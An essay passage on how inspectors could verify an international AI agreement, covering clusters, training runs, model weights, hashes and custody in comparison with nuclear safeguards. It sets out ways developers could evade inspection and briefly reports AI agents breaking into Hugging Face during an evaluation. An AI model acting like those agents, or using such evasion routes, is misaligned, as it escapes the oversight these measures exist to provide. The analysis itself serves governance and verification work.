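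An Executive Council would have to approve each challenge inspection by consensus, and at first its only members would be the United States and China, so either government could block an inspection on its own territory. The IAEA's Board, by contrast, can call for urgent access even if the state concerned objects. The draft lets the United States and China gather their own intelligence on compliance, but a state that suspected a hidden cluster might have no lawful way to inspect it. This is a serious weakness because these two countries are the most able to build a hidden cluster.

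Even without a veto, the draft allows at most 20 challenge inspections a year in any one country. Twenty inspections are enough to follow up good intelligence but far too few to search thousands of ordinary-looking buildings.

### Shared buildings and military sites

Many data centres contain both AI chips and ordinary processors, and cloud companies rent the same hardware to many customers. Under the draft, states should avoid putting AI chips in the same facility as unrelated computers, because mixing them could make it harder to verify how the chips are used. Scher and colleagues concede that separating the two may not be worth the cost. A cheaper option would be to put the AI chips in their own hall within a shared facility and give inspectors access to that hall and its power and network connections. This would resemble the special material balance areas around secret steps in a nuclear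 plant. Inspectors could verify computing capacity this way, because an operator cannot copy a chip inside the hall, but they would still need other evidence to establish what the chips were doing.

The draft covers military clusters, whereas comprehensive nuclear safeguards cover only peaceful activities. However, it allows more automated monitoring and less physical access for foreign inspectors at sensitive sites. It acknowledges that other states might consider such differences unfair.

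Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, doubts that governments will allow even the tracking of chips in sensitive military data centres. Barnett, who helped write the draft agreement, points out that even an honest state may be unable to convince its rivals that a closed base contains no large cluster. A full military exemption would be hard to reconcile with the draft's training ban, since a cluster of 1,000 H100-equivalents could break the ban in 23 days.

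Inspectors might be able to work from outside a site's fence. Under a 1987 US-Soviet missile treaty, inspectors monitored the gates of former missile plants without entering. AI inspectors could measure a military base's electricity supply, which limits how many chips the base can run. A base that used 0.5 MW in total could not run 1,000 H100s at full power. The state would have to disclose any generators on the base, and the measurement would be of little use at a large base that needed many megawatts for other purposes.

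### What could inspectors conclude?

Baker and colleagues distinguish between undeclared use of known data centres and hidden or decentralised collections of chips. Under a cluster mandate, inspectors could establish with some confidence that declared sites had the capacity and connections the state had reported. They would need the wider access in Article VII to rule out forbidden use of those sites. They could be more confident that a state had no hidden cluster of 100,000 H100-equivalents than that it had no hidden cluster of 1,000.

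This last conclusion is weaker if training is spread over many sites. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2025) gives the example of 100,000 H100s divided among 20 data centres with 5,000 each. Each would be far above the draft's limit, so a state would have to declare it. If the state hid them instead, satellites might miss them, because each would use only about 5 MW, below the level at which satellite detection is known to be reliable.

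Smaller sites also raise a legal problem. The draft treats chips that work on the same task as one cluster, wherever they are and however slow their connection, so it covers a group of small sites that train a model together. But inspectors would have to discover the joint training run before they knew the cluster existed, and if the owners kept the cooperation secret, none of the sites would have to appear in a declaration.

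Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, calculates that developers could get around the draft's training ban by pooling sites that are each below its cluster limit, and recommends a memory limit and a chip registry. Rahman works at the same institute as the people who wrote the draft, so this correction comes from a supporter of its aims. Barnett also suggests a memory limit for unmonitored clusters, and a lower size limit if that proves insufficient. Either change would bring more small owners under inspection, and a lower size limit would make tracking more intrusive.

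Baker and colleagues deliberately exclude small sites and cover only the use of thousands of chips for several months. This makes inspection easier and protects smaller users' privacy, but it doesn't fit a ban that someone can break with 1,000 chips in 23 days. A cluster mandate with a limit as low as the draft's would need a chip registry to cover the sites that inspectors have no right to visit routinely.

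## What could inspectors examine under a mandate on training runs?

Even a complete account of a country's clusters would not show what they had computed. A mandate on training runs would cover that directly, but its safeguarded object would be an activity, which inspectors cannot find in storage and seal as they can nuclear material. A run begins when a developer starts changing a model's weights and ends when the developer stops. It leaves records such as code, logs and saved copies of the weights. Inspectors would mostly check that those records were accurate and that no run was missing from them.

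### Estimating the size of a run

For most language models, engineers can estimate the size of a run from two numbers:

*training FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens*

Parameters are the individual numbers that make up the weights. Tokens are the pieces of text, typically short words or parts of longer ones, that the model learns from. For each token, the chips perform about two operations per parameter (a multiplication and an addition) to produce a prediction, and about four more to work out how to adjust the weights. A model with 70 billion parameters that trains on 15 trillion tokens therefore needs:

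*6 × 70 billion × 15 trillion = 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP*

An inspector can check this figure against the hardware. At 50% utilisation, 4,000 H100s would take about 37 days to do that much arithmetic. If the logs showed the same chips busy for 60 days, the chips either ran at lower utilisation or also did other work.

The formula needs adjusting for some designs. In a "mixture of experts" model, only some of the parameters handle each token, so engineers count only those. An inspector who knew that a model had 600 billion parameters, but not that it used only 40 billion for each token, would overestimate its training compute by a factor of 15. A useful declaration would therefore have to describe the model's design as well as its size.

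### What counts as one run?

The formula works best for pre-training, the large first run in which a language model learns from a huge body of text. Developers then usually apply reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks such as mathematics problems. Software or people score the attempts, and training makes successful behaviour more likely. The chips perform about two operations per parameter for each token of an attempt, and another six if the model then learns from that attempt.

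Suppose the 70-billion-parameter model generates 8 trillion tokens of attempts and learns from all of them. Its size depends on which stages a rule includes:

| Stage | FLOP in this stage | Total so far |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | 6.3 × 10²⁴ | 6.3 × 10²⁴ |
| Learning from the attempts | 3.4 × 10²⁴ | 9.7 × 10²⁴ |
| Generating the attempts | 1.1 × 10²⁴ | 1.08 × 10²⁵ |

The EU's AI Act imposes extra duties on models whose training compute exceeds 10²⁵ FLOP. This model exceeds that threshold only if the count includes the compute used to generate the attempts, a stage in which the weights do not change.

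Inspectors could measure the result of a run instead of its size, but that would not fully solve the problem. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has proposed that AI companies adopt common limits based partly on pre-training loss, which measures how well a model predicts text. But Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, points out that this measure does not depend on the reinforcement learning stage. Two models with the same loss could therefore differ greatly in what they can do.

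Synthetic data, meaning text that another model has written for use in training, raises a similar problem. The preamble to the AI Act counts the computation used to generate it, along with pre-training and fine-tuning (further training that adapts an existing model). But a developer may buy the data from a company that will not reveal how much computing power it used. A small model can also learn a good deal from the output of a much larger one without its developer carrying out a large run.

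Some developers merge models by averaging their weights, which takes almost no computing power. If two models each took 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, a rule that counted only the last step would count almost none of that compute toward the merged model. Adding the two totals gives 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is fairer if the models were trained separately. If they share a pre-training run, adding the totals counts that run twice.

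An abandoned run, such as a failed experiment, contributes nothing to the final weights, so it makes sense to leave it out when measuring a finished model. Inspectors would still need to know about it, because it used chip time and left behind weights that the developer could return to later.

The most workable definition of a training run would count every computation that changed the model's weights or the earlier weights they came from, plus any that produced data for that training, and count each one once. Every declared run would have to start from random weights or from the product of another declared run. Otherwise a developer could split a run of 10²⁵ FLOP into ten consecutive runs of 10²⁴ and present each as a separate, smaller project.

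An ancestry rule also has to deal with companies that modify someone else's model. Under the European Commission's 2025 guidelines, a company that modifies a general-purpose model generally takes on a provider's duties for it only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. For the 70-billion-parameter model after pre-training, that threshold would be 2.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP. This spares thousands of small companies from regulation, but a treaty on dangerous capabilities might need a lower threshold, since brief further training can change a model's behaviour considerably.

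### Laws that already use training compute

Legislators in Europe and the United States already use training compute to decide which developers face extra duties. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler (2024) recommend a limited role for compute thresholds. A threshold would pick out models for further scrutiny, such as evaluations and risk assessments, whose results would help regulators choose appropriate safeguards.

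The EU's AI Act mostly follows this pattern. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk", roughly a risk of large-scale harm across the EU, once the model's cumulative training compute exceeds 10²⁵ FLOP. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold or learning that it will. The provider can argue that its model doesn't pose systemic risk, and the Commission can also classify models below the threshold as posing it.

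Compute is the trigger, but officials examine the model. They can start with paperwork under Article 91, reproduced in SpringLex's *Article 91 Power to request documentation and information* (2024), which lets the Commission request the provider's technical documentation and any further information it needs to assess compliance. The documentation covers the computing resources used in training, so officials can at least check whether the declared FLOP figure is plausible.

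If the documents are not enough, the Commission can evaluate the model. According to the European Commission's *Article 92*, officials or independent experts can request access through APIs, which let other software send requests to the model, or through other means, including source code. They might test, for example, whether the model gives useful help with a cyberattack. They would not need to repeat any of the model's training, and the result would not show whether the provider had reported its compute honestly.

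This power also covers general-purpose models below 10²⁵ FLOP when officials check compliance with the rules for those models. The threshold mainly determines which duties apply and which models the Commission can investigate for systemic risk.

A draft of the detailed rules went further than the article's wording. Digital Watch's *European Commission consultation closes on draft AI Act procedure rules* lists model weights and the infrastructure that hosts the model among the things the European Commission might request access to. The final regulation took effect on 10 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. It requires the Commission to specify the technical means of access in each decision and to choose means that suit the aims of the evaluation.

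The European Commission's AI Office gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026 and sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that providers of systemic-risk models received additional questions. The office is also consulting experts about "embedded evaluations" of these models, according to the Commission's *Call for participants*.

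It may not have enough people to examine many models closely. Its evaluation unit had 36 staff when enforcement began (Stan 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast that between 103 and 306 models would exceed 10²⁵ FLOP by the end of 2028.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The count includes the original run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification by the developer. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a safety framework, and all covered developers must report critical safety incidents to the state. New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, also uses a threshold of 10²⁶ operations and requires developers to report safety incidents within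 72 hours. Neither law sets up inspections of training runs, so both rely heavily on developers to count their own compute correctly.

The 10²⁶ trigger also misses some leading models. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report, says that Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with less computing power than that and now recommends a threshold of 10²⁵. The forum post *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) says Anthropic has clarified that its figures include reinforcement learning. If so, a broader definition of a run would not bring these models under the two state laws.

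### Checking a declared run

None of these laws provides a way to verify a developer's account of its training. Yonadav Shavit proposed one in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), whose title refers to a DeepMind language model. In Shavit's system, chips occasionally save a record of the weights in their memory, developers keep enough information about each run to explain those records, and governments track the chip supply so that nobody can assemble a large untracked cluster.

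The second part relies on hashes, which are short codes that software calculates from files. Any change to a file produces a different code, and nobody can work backwards from the code to the contents. A developer can therefore give inspectors the hash of a secret dataset now and show them the data later, and the inspectors can confirm that the data has not changed.

The check of a declared run would go roughly as follows:

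1. Before training, the developer fixes the code, the settings, the starting weights and the order in which the model will see the data. It gives inspectors hashes of all of them.
2. During training, the developer regularly saves checkpoints, which are copies of the weights and of the other values needed to resume the run. It sends inspectors a hash of each one.
3. Inspectors then choose some segments of the run at random, each lying between two checkpoints.
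4. On a computer that both sides trust, they load the first checkpoint, confirm that it matches its hash, and repeat the training steps with the recorded data.
5. They compare the weights they get with the developer's next checkpoint.

The second step must come before the third, because a developer who knew which segments inspectors would choose could compute those honestly and invent the rest. *SciCheck* (2026), a design for verifying scientific training runs, prevents this by drawing the segments with random numbers generated only after the developer has committed to its checkpoints. *OVIG* (2026), a similar design for companies that train models on a client's behalf, also fixes the data schedule in advance, so the company can't later pick whichever data best explains its result.

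Inspectors can reduce the computation needed for the check by re-running a random sample of segments. If the developer of the 70-billion-parameter model divided its pre-training run into 1,000 segments and faked 50 of them, inspectors who re-ran 60 would have about a 96% chance of choosing at least one fake. They would need 3.8 × 10²³ FLOP, or about nine days on 1,000 H100s. If the developer had tampered with only one segment, the chance would fall to 6%. Random re-running is therefore likely to expose a largely invented training history but would probably miss a brief period of training on forbidden data.

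Storage could be expensive too. A full checkpoint for a model of this size takes up about a terabyte, so 1,000 of them would fill about a petabyte. *SciCheck* reduces the storage needed by drawing segments at the end of each pass through the data, after which the developer can delete the unchosen checkpoints.

An honest re-run will not match perfectly. Computers round as they calculate, so chips that add the same numbers in a different order get slightly different answers, and these differences can grow over many steps. *SciCheck* therefore measures how far the re-run ends from the developer's checkpoint, compared with how far the weights moved during the segment. Inspectors have to allow some tolerance, much as they do when weighing uranium, and a dishonest developer could try to hide small changes within it.

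Reinforcement learning is harder to repeat, and Shavit identifies it as a problem when the model gathers its own data during training. A model might search a website that later changes, or be scored by people who would not give exactly the same scores again. Inspectors could repeat the learning steps from saved attempts and scores, but they would also need evidence that the attempts came from the model at that stage of training.

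Even a perfect match would show only that the declared code and data produce the declared weights. A developer might write code that looked harmless but concealed another purpose, or prepare data to make a false history reproducible. Baker and colleagues list tests for such tricks among the unsolved research problems.

### Accounting for all the chip time

Checking declared runs does not reveal a run that the developer has left out, so Shavit proposes starting from the chips. Inspectors would collect a random sample of chips, read the hashed records of weights stored on them, and ask the developer to show which declared run produced each record. A record that matched no declared run would be evidence of a secret one.

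Sampling the records that chips save would work best for large runs. A brief fine-tuning job on a few chips might end before any of them saved a record, or leave so few records that inspectors never sampled one.

The other approach is compute accounting, which treats a cluster's time as something that operators have to account for in full:

*unverified chip-hours = (chips × hours) − chip-hours of verified work*

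An account of how chip-hours were used is the closest thing AI has to a nuclear material balance. A chip-hour cannot be copied, and a chip that spends an hour on one job cannot also run another at full speed during that hour. But unused chip-hours, unlike unused uranium, leave nothing to weigh, so an operator who said that chips had been idle would need evidence such as power readings.

A data centre with 10,000 H100s has 7.2 million chip-hours in a 30-day month. If inspectors verify 7.1 million of them, the unverified 100,000 are only 1.4% of the total, but at 50% utilisation they are enough for 1.8 × 10²³ FLOP. If the same gap appeared every month, the operator could complete a run of 10²⁴ FLOP, the level at which Scher and colleagues would ban training, in about six months. As with a large plutonium plant, a small percentage error can conceal a significant loss.

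An operator could also overstate how long legitimate work took. If a training run needed 3 million chip-hours and the operator declared 4 million, inspectors who re-ran samples would find the arithmetic correct even though the extra million hours had gone to a secret project. Those hours would provide 1.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP. To catch this, inspectors would need to know how efficiently the declared work should run on that cluster and how much power it should use. Operators might also repeat the same calculation, or submit one job to account for two periods of chip time.

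Much of a cluster's time may go to inference, the ordinary use of a finished model. Inspectors would have to verify that work too, or show that it could not be training. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests limiting the connections between groups of chips, which would not require inspectors to see any code. In its example, 128 chips can exchange data quickly with each other but only slowly with anything else. The slow connections are enough to send text to users but not to exchange the much larger updates involved in training one model across many groups.

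The method works better for a high training limit than a low one. At 50% utilisation, 128 H100s could reach 10²⁴ FLOP by themselves in about six months, but would need about five years to reach 10²⁵. Generating attempts for reinforcement learning could also look like ordinary use, because most of what leaves the chips is text.

### What is still unbuilt

Inspectors could not carry out most of this today. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, by Scher and Thiergart, judges that the vast majority of the approaches it examines need years of research and development. According to the paper, governments could often compensate by giving inspectors more physical access. For example, classifying computing work from power use alone would probably be difficult if a government was trying to disguise the work, but temporary access to the code could provide reliable examples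 for comparison.

Baker and colleagues propose power meters and network monitors for existing clusters, but these also have significant gaps. For instance, nobody has a proven method of confirming from intercepted data that a cluster ran only its declared work, and engineers still need to design suitable sensors and tamper-proof enclosures. Chips could instead log their own activity, but this also poses unsolved technical problems, and operators might have to replace insecure chips first.

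A more ambitious device would sit beside each AI chip in a sealed enclosure. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* describes how it could count operations without counting any twice, record hashes of the training data, and support a claim that the chip had not done a certain kind of work. If someone broke into the enclosure, the device would erase its secret keys. Scher and Thiergart estimate that engineers could design and test one version in less than two years and then add it to existing chips.

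People could provide evidence sooner. Baker and colleagues include whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and national intelligence among their verification methods, and consider the first two relatively simple to set up. A large training project involves many engineers, any of whom might reveal a false declaration. But the value of this evidence depends on how many people know about the violation and how loyal they are, so a government could keep a secret project small to avoid exposure.

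Under a treaty signed soon, inspectors could therefore check declared runs with some confidence, but they could not account for nearly all chip time, which the more advanced designs are meant to make possible.

### Keeping the records secret

A nuclear inspector can weigh a cylinder of uranium without learning how to build a centrifuge, but an inspector who re-runs part of a training run needs the actual code, data and weights. The code may contain methods that give a company its lead, and the choice and mixture of data can be just as valuable. A rival who copied them could avoid years of expensive experiments.

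Nuclear safeguards protect secret steps in a plant by placing them inside special material balance areas. If inspectors treated a computing hall the same way, measuring only the electricity entering it and the data leaving it, they might estimate how much computation had taken place, but they would not learn what data the model had trained on.

Inspectors could re-run the samples on a computer that both sides trust. The developer has to be confident that it cannot leak the code or data, and the inspectors have to be confident that the developer has not rigged it to report a match. The two sides might inspect its chips together, keep it disconnected from any network, and allow only a short result to leave the room. Scher and Thiergart call mutually trusted computing infrastructure "a tall order" between rival states. The trusted computer could be a much smaller cluster than the one used for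 the original training, which should make it easier to examine and guard.

Cryptographers are working on a way to avoid sharing the records at all. In a zero-knowledge proof, one party shows that a statement is true without revealing the information behind it. A developer might prove that a particular dataset produced a particular model while keeping both secret. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey of the field, describes a system called ZkAudit, in which the developer first commits to its data and weights and proves that training on the data produced the weights. An auditor can later request the result of a calculation on the hidden data. In principle, that calculation could check for prohibited material.

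The survey finds that proving training is much harder than proving inference, because training takes far longer and every step depends on the ones before it. Existing systems are early prototypes, so inspectors could not rely on this method for a frontier model under a treaty signed now. Until it improves, a mandate on training runs would need strict limits on who could handle the records, where, and what they could take away. INFCIRC/153 already lets states keep sensitive plans on their own premises, and negotiators of an AI treaty could apply the same rule to training code.

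Some developers may accept closer access than this suggests. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* gives figures for how the company divides its computing power between uses. Anthropic also plans to host evaluators from several outside organisations and give them access to internal systems and data comparable to that of its own risk assessment teams. Voluntary arrangements like these could give inspectors experience with sensitive records, but the company chooses its evaluators and, unlike under a treaty, can end the arrangement.

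### From declaration to finding

Under a mandate on training runs, a developer would declare each run above an agreed size, including its purpose, the model's design, the planned FLOP, the cluster and any earlier model it started from. If the agreement required approval, the developer would have to declare the run before starting it. Inspectors could then compare the plan with the chips' progress, and the developer would need fresh approval if the run was going to exceed its declared size. Developers would not have to declare small runs unless they were part of a larger model's ancestry.

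The developer would keep the code, data, checkpoints and logs that inspectors needed to repeat parts of the training. Because someone can resume training years later, it would make sense to keep at least the hashes and a summary of each run for as long as anyone used the model or models derived from it. The most useful independent records would come from the data centre, especially if another company owned it. Its power readings, chip logs and rental bills could reveal a run that was longer or larger than the developer reported.

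Inspectors would visit the clusters where training took place and the trusted computer where they re-ran samples. They might also interview engineers at the developer's offices, even if those offices held no AI chips. But they would have access only to places and people connected to a training run, so a research group that published new training methods but trained no large models could remain outside the mandate.

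If the tools worked, inspectors could conclude that a declared run had used roughly the stated amount of computing power, that the declared code and data had produced the resulting weights, and that known clusters had too little spare time for another large run. They could not rule out a run on a hidden cluster without the searches that a chip or cluster mandate would provide. A correct FLOP figure also would not show that a model was safe.

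### After training ends

The main gap in this mandate is that a model can become more capable, or cause harm, without further training or any change to its weights. A user can give it more time to reason about a question, or ask for many answers and keep the best. Software can turn it into an agent that uses tools and takes actions on other computers, and many copies can divide up a task.

The computation involved can also be small by the standards of training. If the 70-billion-parameter model generated 10,000 tokens for each of a million tasks, it would need about 1.4 × 10²¹ FLOP (2 × 70 billion × 10 billion tokens). That is less than a seventh of the 10²² FLOP at which Scher and colleagues would require approval for a training run. Lowering the threshold would not bring this work under the mandate, because the threshold applies to training runs and this is inference.

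In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during an evaluation rather than a training run. Accurate training records may help investigators understand how a model gained an ability, but they do not show which tools it later received or what its users asked it to do.

Drafters could narrow the gap by using the run only as a trigger, as the EU does, and giving inspectors a continuing right to test the model it produced. They could require new tests when a developer gave the model access to powerful tools or deployed it in a new way. The developer would have to report those changes, and inspectors would need access to the system in use as well as its training records. Inspectors would also need to know where copies of the model were running, which the records of a finished run cannot show.

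## What could inspectors examine under a mandate on model weights?

Under a mandate on model weights, inspectors would mainly find and guard the copies of finished models. The weights carry a model's capability, so they look like AI's counterpart to plutonium separated from used reactor fuel. Both are products of a long, expensive industrial process, and anyone who obtains either can skip most of it. But unlike someone stealing plutonium, a thief can copy a model and leave the original in place.

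### How closely do weights resemble plutonium?

Nuclear material suits safeguards because it is necessary for a weapon, scarce, measurable, conserved and always physically somewhere. Model weights resemble it most in being necessary. The US Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), an export rule from the last days of the Biden administration, explains that a model without trained weights produces meaningless outputs. A rival who had the rest of the software would still need thousands of advanced chips to train new weights. But unlike plutonium, weights can be used remotely, by customers who access a model over the internet without holding its weights.

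The first copy of a leading model's weights is scarce, but further copies are easy to make. At two bytes per parameter, the weights of a 70-billion-parameter model take up 140 gigabytes, which fits on a pocket-sized drive. A 10-gigabit-per-second connection can send them anywhere in under two minutes.

Inspectors can measure a file's size exactly, but they learn little from it, because a file of random numbers can be as large as a leading model. Engineers can also shrink a model by rounding its weights, a technique called quantisation. Going from 16 bits per weight to four cuts the 140 gigabytes to 35 and usually preserves most of the model's ability, whereas two kilograms of plutonium cannot replace eight.

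Each copy of the weights is stored on a device somewhere, but the model as a whole has no single location, because a company with millions of users loads the same weights onto chips in many data centres and keeps backups elsewhere. Weights also lack conservation, the property on which the nuclear balance equation rests.

### Why copying leaves no gap in the accounts

Suppose a developer declares one file of weights on one server in January. In March an employee copies it onto a portable drive and takes the drive home. Inspectors return in December, find the file and draw up the balance:

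*1 (opening stock) + 0 (additions) − 0 (removals) − 1 (closing stock) = 0 unaccounted for*

The accounts balance even though an unrecorded second copy now exists. They would also balance if the employee had made a thousand copies. If someone took 8 kilograms of plutonium from a store of 400, inspectors would find 392 kilograms and know that some was missing.

Drafters could try to fix the equation by counting every copy as new production, which the operator would have to record. Nuclear accounts already include an entry for the plutonium a reactor creates, and inspectors can check it by estimating the expected amount from the reactor's fuel and power output. Copying a file leaves no trace in the original, so the only evidence would be in computer logs, which the operator usually controls.

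The records would also change constantly, because a server copies the weights from storage into its chips' memory each time it starts the model, and engineers add and remove servers as demand changes. Inspectors therefore could not treat every new copy as suspicious.

Inspectors of model weights also could not tolerate small errors. Nuclear inspectors can accept some uncertainty in a material balance as long as it stays well below the amount needed for a weapon. With weights, one missed copy is enough to give someone the whole model, and that person can make more copies.

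### The US attempt to control weights

The 2025 export rule is the one major legal attempt to control weights as items. It created Export Control Classification Number 4E091 and, according to Steptoe's *Trump Administration Charts New Path on AI Export Controls*, would have imposed the first export controls on model weights.

The category covered the weights of unpublished models trained with 10²⁶ or more operations, including any later fine-tuning. Exporting them to any country would have required a licence. Officials would have presumed approval for the 18 countries listed as US partners, including Japan and Germany, and refusal for all others. Many companies based in the partner countries could have used an exception instead of applying. The rule also covered models trained abroad on chips subject to US export law.

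The Bureau of Industry and Security said it was so strict because a single diversion could give a terrorist group permanent access to everything a model can do, and because diversion was unusually likely when basic computer equipment can store, copy and send weights. The agency set the threshold at 10²⁶ training operations because weaker models were already stored around the world and available from foreign sources. It acknowledged that training compute was only a proxy for a model's performance and that better measures might appear.

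The threshold has become outdated. Anthropic says most of the Claude models it released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, so the category would not have covered them.

Published weights, usually called open weights, were exempt. The agency knew of no open-weight model above the threshold, and it judged that the benefits of publication outweighed the risks for the moment. Small companies had used open weights to build translation software, for example, and independent researchers could study the models for dangers. The exemption also covered published models that someone had trained further, up to a limit that was never below 2 × 10²⁵ operations. That is twice the total at which the EU presumes that a model poses systemic risk.

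A further exemption would have let the threshold rise as published models improved. It excluded unpublished models that were less powerful than the best published one, because nobody would have a reason to steal them. If someone had published a model as capable as one trained with 3 × 10²⁶ operations, unpublished models trained with fewer operations would have become exempt from the export controls.

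On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would withdraw the rule and not enforce it. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025) said that the rule would have stifled innovation, burdened companies and damaged relations with dozens of countries by giving them second-tier status. None of these objections concerned weights in particular, so the withdrawal is poor evidence that weights are impossible to control. Because nobody enforced the rule, there is also no evidence that its approach would have worked.

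Category 4E091 remained in the regulations for another 18 months. The chip rule of 19 November 2026 formally withdrew most of the earlier rule and, as Morrison Foerster note, removed the category for weights. US export law now concentrates on hardware. Besides the controls on data centres that serve Chinese companies, the Bureau of Industry and Security requires a licence to send advanced chips to five more countries where it sees a high risk of diversion: Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. Companies with US headquarters are exempt if the exporter reports the shipments. An exporter may therefore need a licence to ship servers to Malaysia, but no longer needs one under 4E091 to send a model to run on them.

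Remote use of a model is restricted even less. According to Wiley Rein's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, US officials have long held that a company exports nothing when foreigners use software on its US servers, provided they cannot download it. The November rule narrowed this position for computing power but did not overturn it. Even under 4E091, customers could use the most advanced models over the internet.

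### What a hash can identify

Inspectors who cannot count copies could still identify which model they are inspecting. A developer would declare the hash (a short identifying code) of each set of weights, and inspectors could later recalculate it on a computer they trust. If the codes match, the file is almost certainly identical to the declared one.

This precision is also a limitation, because one more step of training or a harmless change of file format changes the hash completely. Developers adjust their models often, and each new version would need its own entry in a register, with a note of the version it came from.

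Three kinds of undeclared model would escape a check based on hashes alone:

| Undeclared model | Same hash as the declared model? | What inspectors would need |
|---|---|---|
| Exact copy | Yes | The copy itself, or a record of the transfer |
| Fine-tuned or quantised version | No | Both sets of weights, to compare them directly |
| Model distilled from the declared one | No | The training data, or records of the questions its developer asked |

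An exact copy would match the register, but inspectors would have to find it first. Fine-tuning usually changes each weight only slightly, so inspectors who had both the original and the fine-tuned file could often tell that one came from the other. They could not tell this from the hashes, because similar files do not have similar hashes. A determined operator could reorder the weights in ways that leave the model's answers unchanged but make a direct comparison harder.

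Distillation is the most difficult case. A developer asks an existing model many questions and trains a new model on the answers. The new model can acquire much of the original's ability even if its developer never had the original weights, and the two models' weights may not resemble each other at all.

The training can also be small. For a new model with 8 billion parameters that learns from 1 trillion tokens of answers, it would take:

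*6 × 8 billion × 1 trillion = 4.8 × 10²² FLOP*

That is less than a two-thousandth of the 4E091 threshold. The category counted the computing power used to train a model but not to collect its data, so it would probably have ignored the computing power that went into the original model. Inspectors would have a better chance of noticing the questions, because a trillion tokens is a very large order for one customer, though a developer could spread it over thousands of accounts.

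### Guarding the copies

Since inspectors could not rely on a count, they would have to rely on custody, the rules about where weights are kept and who can access them. INFCIRC/153, by contrast, makes material accountancy the fundamental measure and treats containment and surveillance, such as seals and cameras, as complementary. Inspectors can weigh plutonium again if a seal on its store breaks, but if the security around a set of weights fails, measuring the file again will not show whether anyone copied it.

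The withdrawn US *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)*, archived in AGORA's collection of AI laws, shows what custody conditions might look like. It would have required operators of approved data centres outside the United States to keep covered weights on devices that no other organisation used, vet staff with unescorted access and run a programme to detect insider threats. An accredited outside assessor would have certified the general security controls each year. Inspectors could check all these conditions without opening the weights.

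Operators also had to review every connection through which someone might reach the weights, directly or indirectly, and limit its output rate to what its legitimate purpose required. If that rate would still let someone extract the weights within six months, the connection could offer only a narrow service, such as answering questions.

For the 140-gigabyte model, six months is about 15.8 million seconds:

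*140 billion bytes ÷ 15.8 million seconds ≈ 8,900 bytes per second*

That is roughly 1,500 English words per second. A popular chatbot produces far more, so a rate limit alone could not protect its weights. Inspectors would also have to check that the connection could send only answers. A backup server has little reason to send anything out, so a strict limit would suit it well.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* reaches a similar conclusion. To monitor a model in use, a government would need to know about every running copy, so Scher and Thiergart suggest using strong security to keep the weights inside a data centre and then watching that data centre closely.

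Horowitz and Kahn doubt that governments can prevent models from spreading, since trained models are software and companies profit from making them widely available. Their objection is strong for models that customers install on their own computers, but weaker for models that companies offer only over the internet. Those companies can sell access to millions of people without giving any of them the weights, so a custody rule would fit their business fairly well.

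Custody also has to start early, because the accounts would not show a copy made before they began. Weights exist from the start of training, when they are usually random numbers, but by the end of a large run they may have been valuable for weeks. Under a rule like 4E091, a developer could save a checkpoint after 9.9 × 10²⁵ operations and treat it as uncontrolled, although it would be almost as capable as the finished model. A better starting point would be the first checkpoint of any run that the developer expects to pass the threshold.

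### Testing the model that people use

A developer might give inspectors a cautious model to test and offer the public a different one. Scher and Thiergart propose checking for this with trusted execution environments, which are protected areas of a processor that can run approved code while hiding the data inside. Inspectors and the developer would agree on the testing software. The protected area would confirm which weights and code it had loaded, and inspectors would compare these with the weights and code the developer was using to serve customers.

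Basic versions of this technology are close to ready, but Scher and Thiergart warn that existing AI chips may not withstand attacks by a well-resourced government. Inspectors could also put the same questions to both models and compare the answers. Identical weights can still give different answers because of rounding and deliberate randomness. Baker and colleagues outline ways to control this variation, which would make a mismatch more informative.

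The weights also do not determine everything about a product. A company can change a model's instructions, its filters and the tools it can use without altering the weights, so inspectors would need a description of the surrounding software as well as a matching hash.

The best reason to give inspectors access to weights is that they could test the model as a thief could use it. Developers often train models to refuse dangerous requests, and the Bureau of Industry and Security notes that such safeguards are easier to remove with access to the weights. Inspectors who test only the public version may find that it refuses to help with a biological weapon. If they had the weights, they could remove the safeguards under controlled conditions and measure how much help the model could give.

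Such a test could support one of Baker and colleagues' example rules, which would require developers to measure how much a model increases access to weapons of mass destruction before deploying it widely. If the risk looked unmanageable, developers would have to reduce it and test again. A reassuring result could still be wrong, because testers may fail to find the prompts or further training that bring out an ability. Scher and Thiergart think the science of such evaluations is at an early stage.

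### Examining the secret on the premises

Inspectors would get closer to a model's capability under this mandate than under one on chips, clusters or training runs, but the weights are also the developer's most valuable secret. Drafters could not protect that secret by keeping inspectors away from it, whereas in a nuclear plant the safeguarded object and the main secrets are usually different things.

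Paragraph 8 of INFCIRC/153 lets a state keep sensitive plans on its own premises as long as inspectors can examine them again. An AI agreement could partly follow this approach by forbidding inspectors to remove weights and requiring developers to keep each declared version available for later tests.

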